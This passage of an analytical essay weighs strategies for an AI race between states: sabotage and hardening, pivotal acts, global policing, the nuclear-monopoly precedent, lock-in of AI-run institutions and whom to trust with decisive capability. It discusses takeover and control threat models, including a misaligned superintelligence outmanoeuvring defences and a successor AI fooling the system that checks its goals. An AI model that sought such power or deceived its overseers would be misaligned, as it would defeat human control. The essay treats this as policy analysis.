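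Mazarr would replace the threats with promises between countries not to attack each other's AI projects. Countries would also watch each other closely, avoid falling far behind, and protect themselves by dispersing and hardening their AI infrastructure. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly favours making the country more resilient over trying to win the race or slow it down. Hendrycks and his co-authors would discourage hardening, because a protected project might look like preparation for a bid to dominate. Hardening would reassure or alarm rivals depending on how decisive they thought superintelligence would be.

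### What a racing leader could do about it

People who want to race have three possible answers to the threat of sabotage. The leader could keep its progress secret, protect its data centres, or make its rivals an offer they would prefer to fighting.

A leader probably couldn't hide the existence of a national project, but it might hide how close the project was to finishing. A data centre that switched from ordinary services to automated research could look much the same from outside. The leader could also keep its best models private, as Anthropic has done. This secrecy might prevent an attack by rivals who would otherwise learn that the project was nearly finished. But rivals who don't know its progress may assume the worst, and might attack because they wrongly believe it is close.

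Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that burying a large data centre to fortify it would take three to five times as long as building a normal one and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. A facility that would normally take two years would take six to ten, far longer than Aschenbrenner's two-year lead. Rivals could also sabotage it during construction. Protection against hackers might be quicker, especially if AI systems found and fixed most of the bugs. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if this protection worked too well, rivals might have no option except missiles.

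They also doubt that sabotage could hold AI back forever. Better algorithms and ways to train a model across many sites would eventually make huge data centres unnecessary, leaving saboteurs with fewer obvious targets. This would help the leader, but also every other developer, including the careless ones the leader was racing to stop.

Aschenbrenner proposes offering rivals safety and a share of the benefits once the coalition is clearly going to win. Whether they accept depends on how much they trust the coalition and what they think an attack could achieve. Suppose a rival thinks an attack has a 40% chance of preserving its independence and would otherwise end in defeat or nuclear war. If it considers both outcomes as bad as submission, it should accept the offer only if it thinks the coalition is more than 40% likely to keep its promises.

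Rivals would find an earlier offer easier to trust, because they could still punish the coalition for breaking its word. But they could also demand more in return, and might keep enough power to stop the coalition from taking full control. A guarantee that left their nuclear deterrents intact, for example, would be convincing because the coalition still couldn't overrule them.

### Whether China is racing

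The evidence from 2025 doesn't support the assumption in much of the American debate that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found no sign of such an effort in China's public rhetoric or in the available evidence about its investment and concentration of resources. China's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set targets for how widely people and businesses should use AI, not for reaching superintelligence.

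Mazarr's summary of reports on official Chinese thinking is similar. According to most of these reports, Chinese experts don't expect to suffer a profound strategic disadvantage soon. The experts see a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model, and freely available Chinese models could win influence abroad.

Some Chinese companies have goals more ambitious than the government's official plans. Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a starting point on the way to superintelligence. The Chinese government hasn't necessarily adopted the same goal, but the leading American projects also began at private companies.

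NIPP (2026), a hawkish American defence think tank, argued in July that China knows it is behind in advanced models and the hardware to run them, and benefits if everyone else slows down while it speeds up. This is a good reason for the United States not to rely on China's word alone. But a country that feared American domination, or a loss of control over AI, would also want the leading country to slow down. Wanting to catch up in AI doesn't show that China is seeking the power to overrule every other country.

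These assessments could already be out of date, because they came before METR's report on Anthropic and before Trump created the Super Intelligence Force. Chinese leaders who saw AI as a gradual competition in 2025 may now take the idea of a decisive victory more seriously.

If China still isn't racing, the United States has less need to hurry because of China, and China has less reason to sabotage an American project. If the United States openly declared a race, both the need to hurry and the reason for sabotage would probably grow. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that belief in a race could become self-fulfilling. A leader hoping to finish before its rival took the danger seriously would at least have to avoid announcing the race, but by late 2026 American officials were regularly promising to win it.

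## What the winner would do to end the danger

Even if the leader reaches superintelligence, keeps control of it and survives its rivals' attempts to stop it, the world is still in danger. A careless developer elsewhere could build a misaligned AI, a small group could use AI to make a pathogen, and frightened states could go to war. Barnett and Scher complained that supporters of a national project hadn't explained what the project would do next, and Harris and Harris's answer is redacted.

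There are four main suggestions. The winner could destroy everyone else's means of building dangerous AI in one stroke, or police AI development everywhere for as long as necessary. It could also build defences so good that other people's AI no longer threatened anyone, or use its superiority to negotiate a settlement. Aschenbrenner's plan combines the last three.

### One forcible act

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, made the best-known case for a single act. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he argues that the first people to control a powerful AI must use it for a "pivotal act" that prevents anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. His usual example is burning all GPUs, the chips that most developers use to train AI. The AI might release microscopic machines to find and destroy them. Yudkowsky uses this example only to show roughly how powerful the act would have to be, and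 doesn't advocate burning GPUs.

He thinks the winner has limited time to act. In his illustration, two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others can do it too. Better chips and algorithms then give the same ability to weaker and weaker developers. If the strongest developers all hold back, they only delay the problem, unless hardware and software progress stops everywhere. Building a weak, safe AI doesn't help either. A sponge is very safe, he writes, but it won't stop another company from destroying the world six months later.

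Yudkowsky thinks no weaker act would stop everyone else while requiring only an AI too limited to be dangerous, though many people have looked for one. People can't stop all dangerous projects with their present abilities, because the other developers are about as capable as they are and don't want to be stopped. The AI would therefore have to do things that people can't work out for themselves, and he thinks any AI that capable could also kill everyone. Its developers also couldn't practise, because other people would notice the first failed attempt to burn their chips.

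This is a good argument against modest proposals, such as having chatbots improve public debate. It is less convincing for tasks that people understand but lack the time or staff to do, such as checking all the world's important software for bugs. An AI might do much of this work without being much smarter than the people supervising it. A commenter on *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), an essay by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, pointed out that technical and political ability can partly substitute for each other. A developer backed by several governments could succeed with a weaker AI than one acting alone.

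If the act worked, it would stop rivals from building a misaligned AI until they could replace their chips. It would also deprive small groups of most of the AI they might misuse, but not of any weapon they had already designed. It could easily start a war, since other countries would treat the destruction of their computers as an attack.

In another discussion of Critch's essay, a commenter asked what the developer was supposed to do after melting the GPUs. The commenter argued that every government would consider the developer an enemy and countries would rebuild their chip factories, so the developer would have to be able to defeat every army in the world and would probably have to become the government. Someone replied that the act would count as pivotal only if it also prevented new chips, perhaps with tiny machines that kept destroying them. The first commenter expected people to design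 chips that the machines didn't recognise. A single act would therefore probably not be enough without permanent enforcement.

Yudkowsky himself does not support racing, because he thinks nobody is on course to control such an AI. In 2023 he wrote in *Time* that governments should ban large training runs worldwide and be willing to bomb a data centre that broke the ban.

### The trouble with planning it

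Critch published his essay in April 2022, two months before *AGI Ruin*, after hearing similar arguments from dozens of people. He agrees that if the first developer to build a safe AGI leaves all other projects running, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI eventually. But he doesn't think the developer should shut them down by force, and he argues that even planning to do so would cause harm years before anyone could carry it out.

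Other companies would hear of the plan, perhaps from former employees. They would fear for their property and even their physical safety, so they would race harder and take more risks. The project would also have to hire people who were comfortable treating the rest of the world as an adversary. As it grew, its staff would start to distrust each other, and a new colleague with ordinary doubts might look like a traitor. If the project did get a powerful AI, its staff would feel pressure to use it before anyone could stop them, and might act rashly.

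In a second essay, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch adds that the head of such a company would have reason to fear the staff, because an employee willing to attack other companies for the greater good might also steal the AI and use it against their employer.

Critch wants the world to have ways of destroying dangerous AI hardware in an emergency, such as electromagnetic pulses that don't require a nuclear explosion, but he doesn't want AI developers to be the ones who plan to build them. Before AGI arrives, developers could show alarming new capabilities to influential outsiders, who could then help regulate the technology.

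A critic replied that this hasn't worked for gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous. Scientists have demonstrated the danger and there are plenty of ideas for regulation, but the world hasn't banned it. The United States has paused federal funding for only some of this work. The critic expects AI to be harder to regulate, because its dangers are less obvious and there is much more money in it.

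The same critic thought that acting alone would be far easier than getting the major governments to act together. Critch objected that this ignored the fear and panic that planning to act alone would cause. The critic replied that, even allowing for how others would react, aiming to act alone made success more likely "by multiple orders of magnitude".

But a failed attack could leave the world worse off than failed negotiations, so comparing their chances of success isn't enough. Suppose acting alone has a 20% chance of ending the danger and negotiating has only a 10% chance. If the world has a 50% chance of surviving after failed negotiations but only 40% after a failed attack, its overall chance of survival is 55% with negotiations and 52% with an attack. Critch's critic would need to show that acting alone was much more likely to succeed than negotiating, or that a failed attack would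 do little extra harm.

### Dividing the work among many actors

Critch's alternative is a "pivotal process", in which many states and companies each make part of the change. His example is an "AI immune system", which combines a much more secure internet with a network of electromagnetic pulse emitters that shuts down any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution built all of it and imposed it on everyone, but a pivotal process if some companies designed the emitters and governments installed them in their own countries. Critch doesn't claim that such a process will happen, but he thinks it would be safer, because the world would change gradually and nobody would have to fear one group's plan to transform it.

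Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the immune system sounds less frightening only because Critch leaves it vague. He said someone would have to monitor every computer in the world and do something about countries that refused. He had used burning all GPUs as his example to be frank about how scary any effective plan would be. Another commenter asked what an American system should do if it detected a rogue AI in China or Russia, since firing at it might look like a missile attack.

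Yudkowsky is right that sharing the work doesn't remove the need for force. But states that helped design the system and could inspect it would have less reason to attack it. A pivotal process also doesn't need a single actor with decisive capability, so someone who thinks such a process could work has less reason to want anyone to win a race.

### Policing AI development everywhere

A winner that wanted a nonproliferation regime would limit how capable other people's AI could be. It would track chips, inspect data centres and punish anyone who broke the rules. Finding prohibited projects could be harder than defeating them.

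Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, describes how far this kind of policing might have to go. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been good or mixed, but there might be a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, devastation will at some point become extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

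- States can't reliably prevent individuals and small groups from committing serious crimes.
- No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake.
- People and governments have many different motives, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true. His definition of devastation also includes disasters that humanity could recover from, such as the death of 15% of the world's population.

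Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. The threat of punishment would not deter everyone, and persuading most of the would-be killers not to act wouldn't help much. He suggests that halving their number might cut this kind of risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows whether it would take hundreds of people or just one to devastate civilisation with the next such weapon.

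The police would therefore have to catch people before they acted. In the system Bostrom imagines, everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that send encrypted recordings to computers. AI looks for suspicious behaviour and alerts human officers, who can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. Bostrom estimates that at $140 per person each year, the system would cost less than 1% of world output. For 8 billion people, that is about $1.1 trillion a year.

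Such a system would take years to build, but a dangerous discovery might give only days or hours of warning, so states might have to build it in advance. They would also have to ensure that no country opted out. Bostrom notes that one superpower could in theory do this if it were dominant enough to impose its rules on everyone else. He describes what would stabilise the world but doesn't conclude that anyone should do it, since the same system could keep a tyrant in power.

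A regime for AI would need less surveillance than Bostrom's system if only huge projects were dangerous, because inspectors could concentrate on chip factories and large data centres. But if better algorithms let people build dangerous AI on a few ordinary computers, the regime would have to monitor ordinary computers too, and would come much closer to Bostrom's system.

The police would also have to be extremely reliable. Suppose the world contains 1,000 groups that could build a dangerous AI, and one in 100 of them tries to each year. If the police stop 99% of attempts, one gets through every ten years on average. If half of those end in catastrophe, the remaining risk is about 5% a year, which is higher than the 3% in the earlier example of a dangerous world before superintelligence. To reduce the risk to 0.5% a year, the police would have to stop 99.9% of attempts.

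A regime that good would deal with other people's misaligned AI and with the misuse of new systems. It wouldn't stop people from misusing technology they already had, and the winner might have to fight states that refused to let inspectors in. Better policing at home also doesn't make states more peaceful. Bostrom points out that the bloodiest wars between states have depended on governments that were very good at controlling their own people.

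### Defences built with superintelligence

The winner could instead let others build AI but try to make it harmless. One commenter on *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* suggested that a safe AI could develop vaccines against new viruses, shut down other AIs only if they tried to harm people, and help states reach agreements. The leading project might also gain influence peacefully by selling its products. These measures would be much less invasive than destroying other people's computers, and rivals would have less reason to fear them.

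Defences would probably work best against small groups, provided the defences were ready in time. A superintelligence might design a vaccine in minutes, but people would still have to make and distribute it. Moderna designed its Covid vaccine within days in January 2020, but it took until late 2021 for half the world's population to receive a first dose of any Covid vaccine. If the leader were a year ahead and needed 18 months to protect everyone against a new pathogen, the world would be exposed for six months. A longer lead, or production by robots, could close that gap.

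Bostrom thinks some weapons, perhaps including nuclear weapons, may have no good defence even after technology has developed as far as it can. If the winner did build a reliable missile defence, it could prevent a nuclear war by sharing the defence with everyone. If it kept the defence to itself, it would remove its rivals' deterrent, and they might attack before the defence was ready.

Defences are least convincing against a rival's misaligned superintelligence, which would look for weaknesses the defender had missed. The leader's AI would have to stay far enough ahead to stop it every time. The commenter who suggested defences conceded that a cautious leader might fall behind less careful projects. The leader would then need to restrict those projects as well, which brings back the problem of enforcement.

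### A settlement backed by superiority

The winner could offer rivals the deal Aschenbrenner proposes, in which they would give up their projects in return for security and shared benefits. If rivals trusted the winner enough to accept, it would have much less policing to do, because each government could enforce the rules in its own territory and let inspectors check compliance.

Of the four proposals, a settlement does the most to prevent war between the states that join. It also stops projects that those states control or can find. It doesn't stop a terrorist group or a secret laboratory, so the winner would still need some policing or defences. The United States proposed an agreement of this kind in 1946, when it was the only country with nuclear weapons.

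### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. During those four years, American officials tried to negotiate an end to the nuclear danger, and a few prominent people suggested ending it by force.

In March 1946, a government committee and expert advisers led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer produced the first version of the American proposal, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. According to *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, the report concluded that ordinary inspections would not be enough. An international Atomic Development Authority would take control of the world's uranium and thorium, starting at the mines. Once the controls were working, the United States would give up its bombs.

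The financier Bernard Baruch presented a modified version to the United Nations in June. It added penalties for countries that broke the rules and would have barred any country from vetoing those penalties. A few days later the Soviet Union made a counter-proposal, which the Carnegie Endowment (2005) says would have required the United States to disarm before any such authority existed. Each side wanted the other to take the first big risk. The United Nations' atomic energy commission approved the Baruch Plan at the end of 1946, but the Soviet Union opposed it in the Security Council.

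Stalin had his own bomb project and didn't want an agreement that limited Soviet sovereignty or preserved the American advantage, even briefly. The Americans were not fully committed either. The Carnegie Endowment describes a growing belief among prominent officials that the United States could and should keep its monopoly. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) find that by mid-1946 the administration had given up any hope it had of international control. They call the failure "overdetermined", because the two countries also distrusted each other and had conflicting interests around the world.

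General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote in early 1946 that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's ability to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued in the following years that the West should press the Soviet Union to accept international control, and be prepared to go to war if it refused. In 1948 Winston Churchill told the American ambassador in London that the West should threaten to destroy Soviet cities unless the Soviet Union withdrew from Berlin and East Germany.

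The American government never issued such an ultimatum, and the threat would have been weaker than its monopoly on atomic bombs might suggest. The United States had roughly nine bombs in mid-1946 and 50 in mid-1948. In May 1949 a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon estimated that the planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities could kill 2.7 million people and destroy 30–40% of Soviet industrial capacity. The committee did not expect this to make the Soviet Union surrender, and the Soviet army might have overrun western Europe in response. An American strategy review in 1950 rejected preventive war, partly because many Americans would have found it repugnant.

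The United States also didn't know how much time it had. In July 1949 the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most likely have a bomb in mid-1953. The first Soviet test came eight weeks later, so an American government that planned to strike at the last moment would have waited too long. Spies had helped the Soviet project, but Bostrom reports that without them it would have needed only another year or two.

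### How far the nuclear case carries over

A supporter of racing can fairly say that the United States never had decisive capability. Superintelligence might find every secret laboratory and disable it without killing anyone, so a future winner wouldn't necessarily fail as the United States did in the 1940s. But that failure shows that a four-year monopoly on the most powerful weapon isn't enough, and four years is several times as long as Amodei's estimate of the American lead over China in AI.

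AI would be harder to control than the bomb in several ways. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that private companies do most of the work on AI, that much of the knowledge is public and that the technology is already valuable throughout the economy. Nuclear programmes are also easier to inspect than AI projects. The destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki showed what the bomb could do, but governments may have to agree on rules for AI before it causes anything comparable.

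Zaidi and Dafoe also note that extra nuclear weapons add little once a country can be sure of retaliating after an attack. They see no similar limit for AI. The winner of an AI race might therefore stay ahead even after its rivals matched its first superintelligence, which would give it longer to act. But rivals would have no level of capability at which they could safely stop competing, so a settlement might be harder to reach.

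This evidence comes from a single case. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of 43 works that use the analogy, finds that critics often object to AI proposals based on it because the technologies are so different. The case is more useful for showing how governments behave when they have a temporary advantage than for predicting what will happen with AI.

The International Atomic Energy Agency began work in 1957 with much weaker powers than Baruch had wanted. According to RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, the nonproliferation regime consisted of the measures states would accept rather than the most foolproof ones. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) suggests that such limited, targeted enforcement may also be far more feasible for AI than a powerful monopoly.

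For AI, partial measures might not be enough. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and none has used one in war since 1945. The world could survive having nine nuclear powers because a bomb does nothing until someone decides to use it. If Yudkowsky is right about misaligned superintelligence, a single project that escaped enforcement could cause a catastrophe that nobody intended.

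## Whether the endpoint would stay stable

A winner who stops every dangerous project makes the world safe only as long as the new order lasts. A challenger could become strong enough to overrule the winner. The order could collapse from within, through civil war or neglect. The goals of the people or AI systems in charge could change, or someone could invent a technology that defeats the safeguards.

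Large political orders have rarely lasted as long as this argument needs. In 2011 the complexity scientist Samuel Arbesman found that 41 ancient empires lasted about 220 years on average, and that old empires were about as likely to fall in the next year as young ones. Together, these findings imply a yearly risk of roughly 0.45%. The fall of an empire isn't usually a global catastrophe, but if the winner's order is all that stops people from building dangerous AI, the dangerous period returns when that order falls.

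### How a small yearly risk adds up

Even a small yearly risk of extinction makes long-term survival unlikely if it never falls. The Stern Review, a 2006 report for the British government on the economics of climate change, assumed a 0.1% chance of human extinction each year when it decided how heavily to discount the future. If the risk stays at that level, the chance of extinction is about 9.5% in a century and 63% in a thousand years. As *Extinction risk and longtermism* points out, humanity would then have less than one chance in 22,000 of lasting 10,000 years.

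The cumulative risk over n years is 1 − (1 − μ)ⁿ, where μ is the same residual risk used in the timing formula to find the best arrival date.

| Yearly residual risk (μ) | 100 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.001% | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% |

All the threats to the order count towards this total. If a new challenger, an internal collapse, a change of goals and a new technology each have a 1 in 4,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, their combined risk for that year is already 0.1%.

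Cutting the annual risk from 3% to 0.1% would still be a huge achievement, because it would lower the risk over the next century from about 95% to 9.5%. Someone who mainly cares about the next few generations could reasonably call that a success, but the risk would have to be far lower to satisfy those who hope for a billion years of civilisation. In an example from *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, a risk of 0.001% per thousand years leaves a 0.0045% chance of surviving that long.

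### How an order could last for millions of years

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that AGI could make institutions far more durable than any in history. Lock-in means fixing some feature of the world so that it will very probably last for a very long time. Riedel's extreme case, in *What is lock-in?*, is an AGI-run singleton whose values never change.

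The first step is to preserve the institution's goals. The meaning of a constitution can change over the centuries, and the people who wrote it aren't there to explain it. An AGI could store a much more detailed understanding of what the founders wanted. If scientists learn to copy human brains into computers, the institution could even store copies of the founders' brains.

Computers can keep such a record almost perfectly by storing several copies and correcting any that differ. Suppose each bit (a single 0 or 1) has one chance in a million of flipping between checks. A majority vote reduces the chance of an error to about three in a trillion with three copies, and to about one in 100,000 trillion with five. The copies have to fail independently, so the institution would keep them in different places.

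The next step is to make the institution act on those goals. AI systems would do its work, and they wouldn't age or retire. A system that learns from long experience might slowly change its goals, so the institution could keep an unchanged original and start a fresh copy of it whenever a hard question came up. If the copy disagreed with the system in use, the institution could investigate and reset the system in use if its goals had changed. It could also test copies in a wide range of simulated situations before giving them any power.

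Finally, the institution has to survive attacks and disasters. If a large majority of the world's economic and military powers set it up and let it defend itself, Finnveden and his co-authors think it could pursue its goals for at least millions of years, and perhaps trillions. Widely scattered backups would protect it from natural disasters. Because AI would do the police and military work, rebels couldn't win by persuading soldiers to change sides.

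They claim that this would be feasible, not that anyone will do it. They assume that people can build AGI and, with enough investment, align it. They also assume that one institution already dominates the world, so their argument supports the claim that the result lasts (premise 6) but gives no further reason to think a racing state would achieve that dominance.

Even so, the argument is a good reply to anyone who expects the winner's order to fall because every empire has. In those empires, rulers died, soldiers mutinied, and records and loyalties decayed. An institution run by aligned AI might avoid all of that.

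Shulman also gives broader reasons to expect risk to fall. The reference entry *Time of perils* quotes his view that the rate of existential catastrophe will quite likely approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives. He argues that wealth and technology would protect people from natural disasters, and that cheap detection everywhere would catch new diseases early. He also argues that aligned AI would block misaligned AI and could enforce treaties against weapons of mass destruction. Several of these protections don't depend on one actor winning a race, so they are also reasons to expect safety if many countries share the technology.

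### Succession, new weapons and old mistakes

An institution run by AI needs a rule about whose wishes the AI follows. If the AI obeys whoever holds a certain office, each new holder might change its goals, which would create a strong motive for a coup. If it obeys the founders' recorded wishes instead, nobody can redirect it by taking office, but later generations can't correct it either. *AGI and Lock-in* is most convincing about institutions of this second kind.

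AI systems would have a succession problem of their own whenever a more capable version replaced an older one. The old version would have to check that its successor shared its goals, even though the successor might be clever enough to fool it. The institution could avoid this by never upgrading, but only if it could also stop everyone else from building something better.

New technology could defeat even an institution whose goals never change. The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen (2024) describes the danger from powerful technology as a recurring challenge that includes genetic engineering, nanotechnology and much else besides superintelligence. If one discovery each decade had a 1% chance of defeating the institution's safeguards, that alone would create a yearly risk of about 0.1% and a chance of failure within a thousand years of about 63%.

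A supporter of racing could reply that the number of important technologies left to discover may be limited. If superintelligence found them all within a century, the total risk in this example would be about 10% and would then stop growing. The institution could also use its power to slow research in the most dangerous fields. But if there were no good defence against some of the technologies, the institution would have to keep everyone from getting them for as long as it lasted.

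Mistakes made in a hurry are a more immediate problem. An institution that restores its founders' goals whenever those goals drift will also restore the founders' errors. For example, to get the southern states to join, the framers of the American constitution protected the import of slaves until 1808 and barred any amendment that would end the protection sooner. An order built to last a million years might protect its founders' mistakes without any such time limit.

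A racing developer would have little chance to find such mistakes beforehand. To be 95% confident that a system has less than a 0.1% chance of failing each year, testers would need about 3,000 years of operation without a failure. They could instead run 3,000 copies for one year, but the copies might share a flaw that appears only in circumstances none of them has met. Even Aschenbrenner's six-month stop would be very short for a permanent decision. A careful winner would therefore wait before making anything permanent, provided it could keep the world safe in the meantime.

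### Thorstad on the time of perils

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that the yearly risk will fall as sharply as this strategy requires. In *High risk, low reward* (2023), he challenges the belief that reducing existential risk today has astronomical value. He thinks many people who hold this belief rely on the "time of perils" hypothesis, the idea that risk is high now but will soon drop to a very low level and stay there. Anyone who expects superintelligence to end the danger relies on a version of the same hypothesis.

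He starts with a model in which every century has the same value v and the same risk r of extinction. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r. If r is 20%, the future is worth four centuries like this one, while at 0.1% it is worth nearly a thousand. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth of its level is worth a tenth of v in either case, because the cut lowers the chance of extinction by more in the riskier world, but the future it protects there is expected to be shorter.

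The answer changes if risk is going to fall. Thorstad calculates how much it would be worth to reduce this century's risk from 20% to 18%, depending on how long the danger lasts and how much risk remains afterwards. These are his results, measured in centuries of human life:

| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
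| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 |

The value is large only if the danger is short and the later risk is tiny. People who favour racing expect the danger to last years or decades, which easily meets the first condition. The second is much harder to meet because the risk is measured per century. An endpoint with a risk of 0.1% a year has a risk of about 9.5% a century. If the danger lasts two centuries, his formula gives that endpoint a value of only a fifth of a century.

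Thorstad finds the usual reasons for expecting such a drop too weak. One is that humanity will grow wiser and more united. But since several countries each contain at least 5% of the world's population, he argues that uniting the world would make reducing existential risk at most about 20 times as important to them. Another is that humanity will spread to other planets. That would help against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but most people who think existential risk is high are worried about AI and engineered diseases. A colony on Mars would probably offer little protection against a superintelligence that controlled the Earth.

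Thorstad takes Aschenbrenner's 2020 argument about economic growth more seriously, but he objects that its model treats consumption as the source of the risk, when most of the risk comes from new technology. He adds that safety technology can be dangerous too. For example, a machine that can push an asteroid away from the Earth can also push one towards it. His earlier working paper, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), called the time of perils hypothesis "probably false".

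However, Thorstad sets aside the argument most relevant to racing, that AI could end the danger by putting civilisation under a single entity able to manage every existential risk. He says in a footnote that answering it would raise too many questions about AI for one paper. His criticism therefore doesn't refute the case for racing to a stable endpoint. But if he is right about wisdom, growth and space, superintelligence would have to produce almost the whole drop in risk.

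### Replies to Thorstad

*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a direct reply, objects to treating AI as a danger that returns every century, because superintelligence may pose a risk only during the transition to it. Superintelligence may also be impossible to build, and whether it is possible doesn't change from year to year. But the reply concedes that some risk might persist unless a benign superintelligence gains a permanent advantage over all its competitors.

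Uncertainty about the rate of risk also makes long survival more likely than a single best guess suggests. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the residual risk is 0.1% a year, and a 10% chance that it is practically zero. The chance of lasting 10,000 years is then just over 10%, more than 2,000 times what it would be if the risk were certain to be 0.1% a year. The reply gives a subjective estimate of 5% or 10% that something, such as a benign singleton or space settlement, will secure humanity's long-term survival.

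Thorstad has conceded much of the mathematical point. In a forum discussion, he agreed that, under many assumptions, even a one-in-a-million chance of a strong time of perils can restore astronomical value to reducing risk. But he doesn't think the hypothesis automatically deserves even that probability, because it requires risk, which has recently risen and is still rising, to drop to almost nothing and stay there forever. Without a specific reason to expect this, he thinks the probability could be below one in a billion.

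That seems too low for the version involving AI, because *AGI and Lock-in* gives a specific mechanism. Nobody has shown that the mechanism would work, but error correction is ordinary engineering, and many researchers think the main obstacle, alignment, is solvable.

In *Charting the precipice*, Bernard (2023) takes up the version that Thorstad left out. He divides the argument that aligned AI will bring about a long and valuable future into 18 premises, and thinks a low credence in the whole argument is reasonable. For example, aligned AI might make the world richer without making it much safer, or humanity might survive this danger but face another later. But some of his premises concern ethics and the quality of future lives, so this low credence is not an estimate of the chance that AI could keep risk low.

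The replies give stronger support for trying to survive than for racing as the way to do it. Someone who wants to reduce existential risk can act on a 5% chance of a very long future, because so much is at stake. A government choosing between a race and a slower route can't use the same argument to defend the race, since the slower route might reach the same future. If the race has a 10% chance of producing a lasting endpoint and the slower route has a 12% chance, the enormous value of that endpoint is a reason to go slowly.

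### A tyranny could last just as long

The methods described in *AGI and Lock-in* could preserve bad values as well as good ones. A dictator could keep perfect copies of his wishes, reset any AI that began to question them, and use machines to watch everyone else around the clock. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) explores an unlikely but possible future in which AGI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic and egalitarian institutions. Whoever gained power in that future might be able to use these methods to keep it.

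Some of the weaknesses that threaten a good order have also brought down bad ones. The Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu fled in December 1989 after the army turned against him, which an army of obedient AI systems would not do. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in 2008 that succession is a particular weakness of totalitarian rule. After Stalin and Mao died, their successors gave up much of the terror. An institution that had solved the problem of succession would also have removed this chance for a bad order to change.

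Evidence that superintelligence could make an order last is therefore good news only if the order is worth keeping, and it gives no reason to trust the leader (premise 7).

A lasting order could also be bad without a tyrant. Imagine a well-meaning coalition had taken control in 1800 and permanently imposed the moral views of its most enlightened members. Many of them would have opposed slavery, but few would have given women the vote. People today have no reason to assume they have found all such mistakes, especially on questions that hardly anyone has considered, such as how to treat conscious AI systems.

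### Secure but reversible

A winner could try to prevent catastrophe while leaving almost everything else open. Ord proposes something similar in *The Precipice*. He thinks that once humanity has reached existential security, it should begin a "long reflection", taking as long as it needs to work out what kind of future it wants before doing anything irreversible. The philosopher William MacAskill has also supported the idea.

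The order might permanently ban a few things, such as building uncontrolled superintelligence or making new pandemic weapons, and let people change the rest of its rules. Many constitutions separate permanent rules from those that can be changed. Germany's allows parliament to amend most articles but protects human dignity and the basic principles of democracy from any amendment.

Founders could also give the arrangement an end date, so that people had to renew it. Later generations could then fix mistakes, but they could also abandon the safeguards for bad reasons. Suppose a permanent arrangement has a 20% chance of containing a grave mistake, while a renewable one comes up for renewal every 25 years, with a 2% chance each time that a quarrel ends it and the danger returns. If a century of review lets people correct three-quarters of the possible mistakes, the renewable arrangement has about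 a 12% chance of failure over that century, so it is safer. Over a thousand years, the chance that at least one of the 40 renewals fails is 55%, which is worse than the original 20% even if people correct every mistake.

On these numbers, it makes sense to keep everything reversible for a while and then make some of it permanent. Whether the reversible period counts as a stable endpoint depends on what people can reverse. It does if they can change who governs and what the order is for but can't remove the safeguards against catastrophe, because the yearly risk can then stay low. If they can also vote away the safeguards, the period isn't stable, because the contest could start again. Anthropic would then be right that there is no finish line, even after someone had won.

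An order strong enough to enforce the safeguards may also be strong enough to stay in power past its term. For about three centuries the Romans appointed dictators in emergencies for up to six months, and the dictators gave up their power. But Sulla took the office without a time limit in 82 BC, and Julius Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC. Both had armies loyal to them personally. An AI army loyal to one person could be more dangerous, but the founders could also build it to stop obeying anyone whose term had run out. They would have to get this right the first time, before they handed over command.

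## Who could be trusted with decisive capability

According to Forethought's *AGI and World Government*, the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government, even if nobody planned it. Choosing who builds superintelligence might therefore mean choosing who governs everyone, perhaps for a very long time.

To be trusted with that much power, a holder would have to pass five tests:

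- Good aims. It wants to end the danger, and it cares what happens to people outside its own company or country.
- Competence under pressure. It can make good decisions within days, on poor information.
- Security. Nobody can steal its AI or tamper with it.
- Limits on its own power. Something stops it from turning the AI on its critics or keeping power indefinitely.
- Outside checks. People who don't work for it can find out whether it passes the other tests.

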